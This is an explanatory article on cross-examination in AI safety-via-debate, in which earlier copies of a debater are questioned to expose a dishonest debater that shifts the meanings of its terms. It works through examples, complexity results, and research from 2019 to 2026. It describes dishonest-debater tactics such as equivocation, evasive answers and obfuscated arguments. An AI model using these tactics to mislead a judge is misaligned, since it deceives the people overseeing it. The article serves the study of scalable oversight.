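The copy doesn't know which part of its argument is under attack, so it can't choose the meaning that best defends that part. Copying a language model only requires a saved transcript, as it did for the boundary question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the technique as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate's current context and then asking whether a proposition is true.

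In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air, or only the ice. There are several possible replies:

- **Only the ice.** The honest debater accepts that this displacement increases and attacks the next step. More ice below the waterline doesn't mean that the water spills over.
- **The ice and the air.** The honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks and displaces more water. The air doesn't sink lower, because it escapes.
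- **Sometimes one and sometimes the other.** The honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.
- **Neither, or no clear answer.** The honest debater rephrases the question to meet the stated complaint. If the copies still avoid it, the judge can see that they are being evasive.

In the primes example, the dishonest debater committed to counting numbers above 5 and up to 10, which made the second count false.

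Asking ten copies of a debater makes it hard to keep using a term in two senses. If each copy gives the less common answer 20% of the time, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten will give it. But this can also hurt honest debaters. If each of their copies words its answer badly 5% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten answers will be a bad one, and the rules let the opponent show the judge only that answer. Showing the judge all ten would make it easier to tell an occasional slip from a real double meaning.

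### Concepts too large to describe

In the iceberg example, one clarifying question can be enough because the argument depends on two readings. A concept is harder to handle when describing it takes more text than the judge can read, because any short description fits many precise versions and one answer rules out only some of them.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a computer program that runs for 2ⁿ steps. At every step, the computer's memory holds more than the judge could read in the whole debate. A dishonest debater claims that the program ends in state C, and supports this by naming a state halfway through. If the debater could write out that state in full, at least one half of the run would contain a wrong step. The honest debater could challenge that half, ask for its midpoint and continue in the same way. After about *n* rounds, the judge would have only one step to check.

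A short description of the halfway state does little harm in the first round. The precise halfway state that follows from the known start differs from the one that leads to C in at least one bit, a single 0 or 1 in the memory. The honest debater can ask for that bit and then attack the half that doesn't fit the answer.

A round later, the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch may all be short descriptions. If the memory has 1,000 bits and a description fixes 200 of them, 2⁸⁰⁰ states still fit it, and asking for one more bit leaves 2⁷⁹⁹. Many of these may fit the first half and many others the second, even if none fits both. The dishonest debater can therefore wait to see which half is challenged and then defend it with a state that fits. A commenter on Barnes and colleagues' write-up compared this to a guessing game where a player keeps changing the secret word to fit all the answers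 so far.

Cross-examination prevents this if copies of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate tend to give the same answer about each bit. Those answers in effect commit the dishonest debater to the whole run, even though nobody has written it down. The honest debater is a copy of the same model, so it can predict the answers, find the step where they break the program's rules and steer the debate there. That step involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the dishonest debater then gives a different value for one of them, the honest debater can ask the early copies and show the judge the contradiction.

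In the mathematical version of this result, the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Ordinary debate then lets a fast judge settle any problem in the class PSPACE, and cross-examination extends this to the class NEXP. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NEXP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long. It includes all of PSPACE and is thought to be larger.

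The theorem shows that, in this setting, the judge no longer has to read a full description of every concept. It doesn't show that real debaters will find the flaw, since they can't search an exponentially long argument. The judge in the theorem is also an algorithm that never misunderstands a question. The theorem doesn't establish how often cross-examination would expose an equivocation in an ordinary argument.

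### Evasion, honest ambiguity and unstable play

A dishonest debater could answer every question vaguely, for instance by saying that a claim is badly framed and so neither true nor false. Barnes and colleagues reply that such a debater can't rely on the claim later, because the opponent can show the judge that answer. They still think a mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method.

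Honest debaters also use ambiguous words, especially when they have only 250 characters, so a judge can't penalise ambiguity alone. Cross-examination is meant to distinguish honest debaters from dishonest ones, because an honest debater has one meaning in mind and all its copies can report it. This works less well for questions the debater never considered. A commenter pointed out that two honest copies might well disagree about an obscure, irrelevant question, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. A contradiction should therefore count only if it affects the argument, and the same is true of an ambiguous word when the answers are combined.

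Training could also be unstable. A dishonest debater does best if its copies agree with one another while the opponent can't predict what they will say. But the opponent is also a copy, so it can predict whatever they can. The researchers compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must make the same move but can't agree on it in secret. If a player can predict a teammate's move, the other team can predict it too and beat it. The researchers think this game has no equilibrium, meaning no set of strategies that each side would want to keep. Debaters might then keep changing their strategies instead of settling on honest ones, and the researchers offer no solution to this.

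People are harder to copy than models, so one version for human debaters lets anyone surprised by an answer go back to the round in question, get the opponent to confirm the meaning, and replay the debate from there. This depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back.

Another version uses teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the others debate and write notes about what they mean. If a debater suspects that the opponent has changed a meaning, the opponent's partner returns, reads the debate and notes up to the original statement, and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then sees both answers and tries to tell which one came from the returning partner. A correct guess wins the debate. The researchers had not tested this version, and commenters soon pointed out that a random guess is right half the time, so a debater who expects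 to lose has an incentive to make a challenge.

### From 2020 to the experiments of 2025 and 2026

Follow-up work in 2020 kept cross-examination as the remedy for ambiguity. It also added a person who saw neither the debate nor the answer, but could tell the debaters what the original physics question meant. In factored reasoning, whoever wrote the parent question could do the same for the workers.

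The main finding of that work was a different problem, the *obfuscated argument*, which has a flaw that neither debater can locate. A dishonest debater could often construct one. Signs of this appeared in 2019, when Elizabeth Barnes played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that an argument based on the Bernoulli principle was wrong, but couldn't find the mistake. Cross-examination doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, because the dishonest debater can use every word consistently.

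In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute prefer prover-estimator debate, in which one system breaks a claim into subclaims and another assigns a probability to each. They hope this prevents obfuscated arguments from winning. But a debater could still define a term differently in different subclaims, and judges who see only the smallest subclaims might not notice. They write that cross-examination avoids this failure and prover-estimator debate does not, and they hope someone will combine the two methods. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built what they describe as the first complete working version of prover-estimator debate with language models, and tested it on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers.

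Other recent experiments have mostly measured whether debate leads judges to the right answer, and none seems to have tested whether questioning an earlier copy exposes a changed meaning. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges could ask for clarification during a debate, but the debaters who replied knew what had been said since the statement in question. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports experiments with 507 people in which the researchers assigned the debaters' positions, partly to stop the debaters from exploiting ambiguous language. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, used mathematics problems with known answers.

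Searching for such tests under the name "cross-examination" can turn up a different procedure. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses "debate with cross-examination", in which the examiner accepts or disputes the other side's probability estimates as they come, rather than questioning an earlier copy.

Newer theory concentrates on finding the faulty step. The method in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) lets an honest debater lead the judge to a flawed subclaim whenever the original claim is wrong. An argument that uses a term in different senses may have no flawed subclaim, because each one is true as its judge reads it. The debaters would first have to settle what the words mean.
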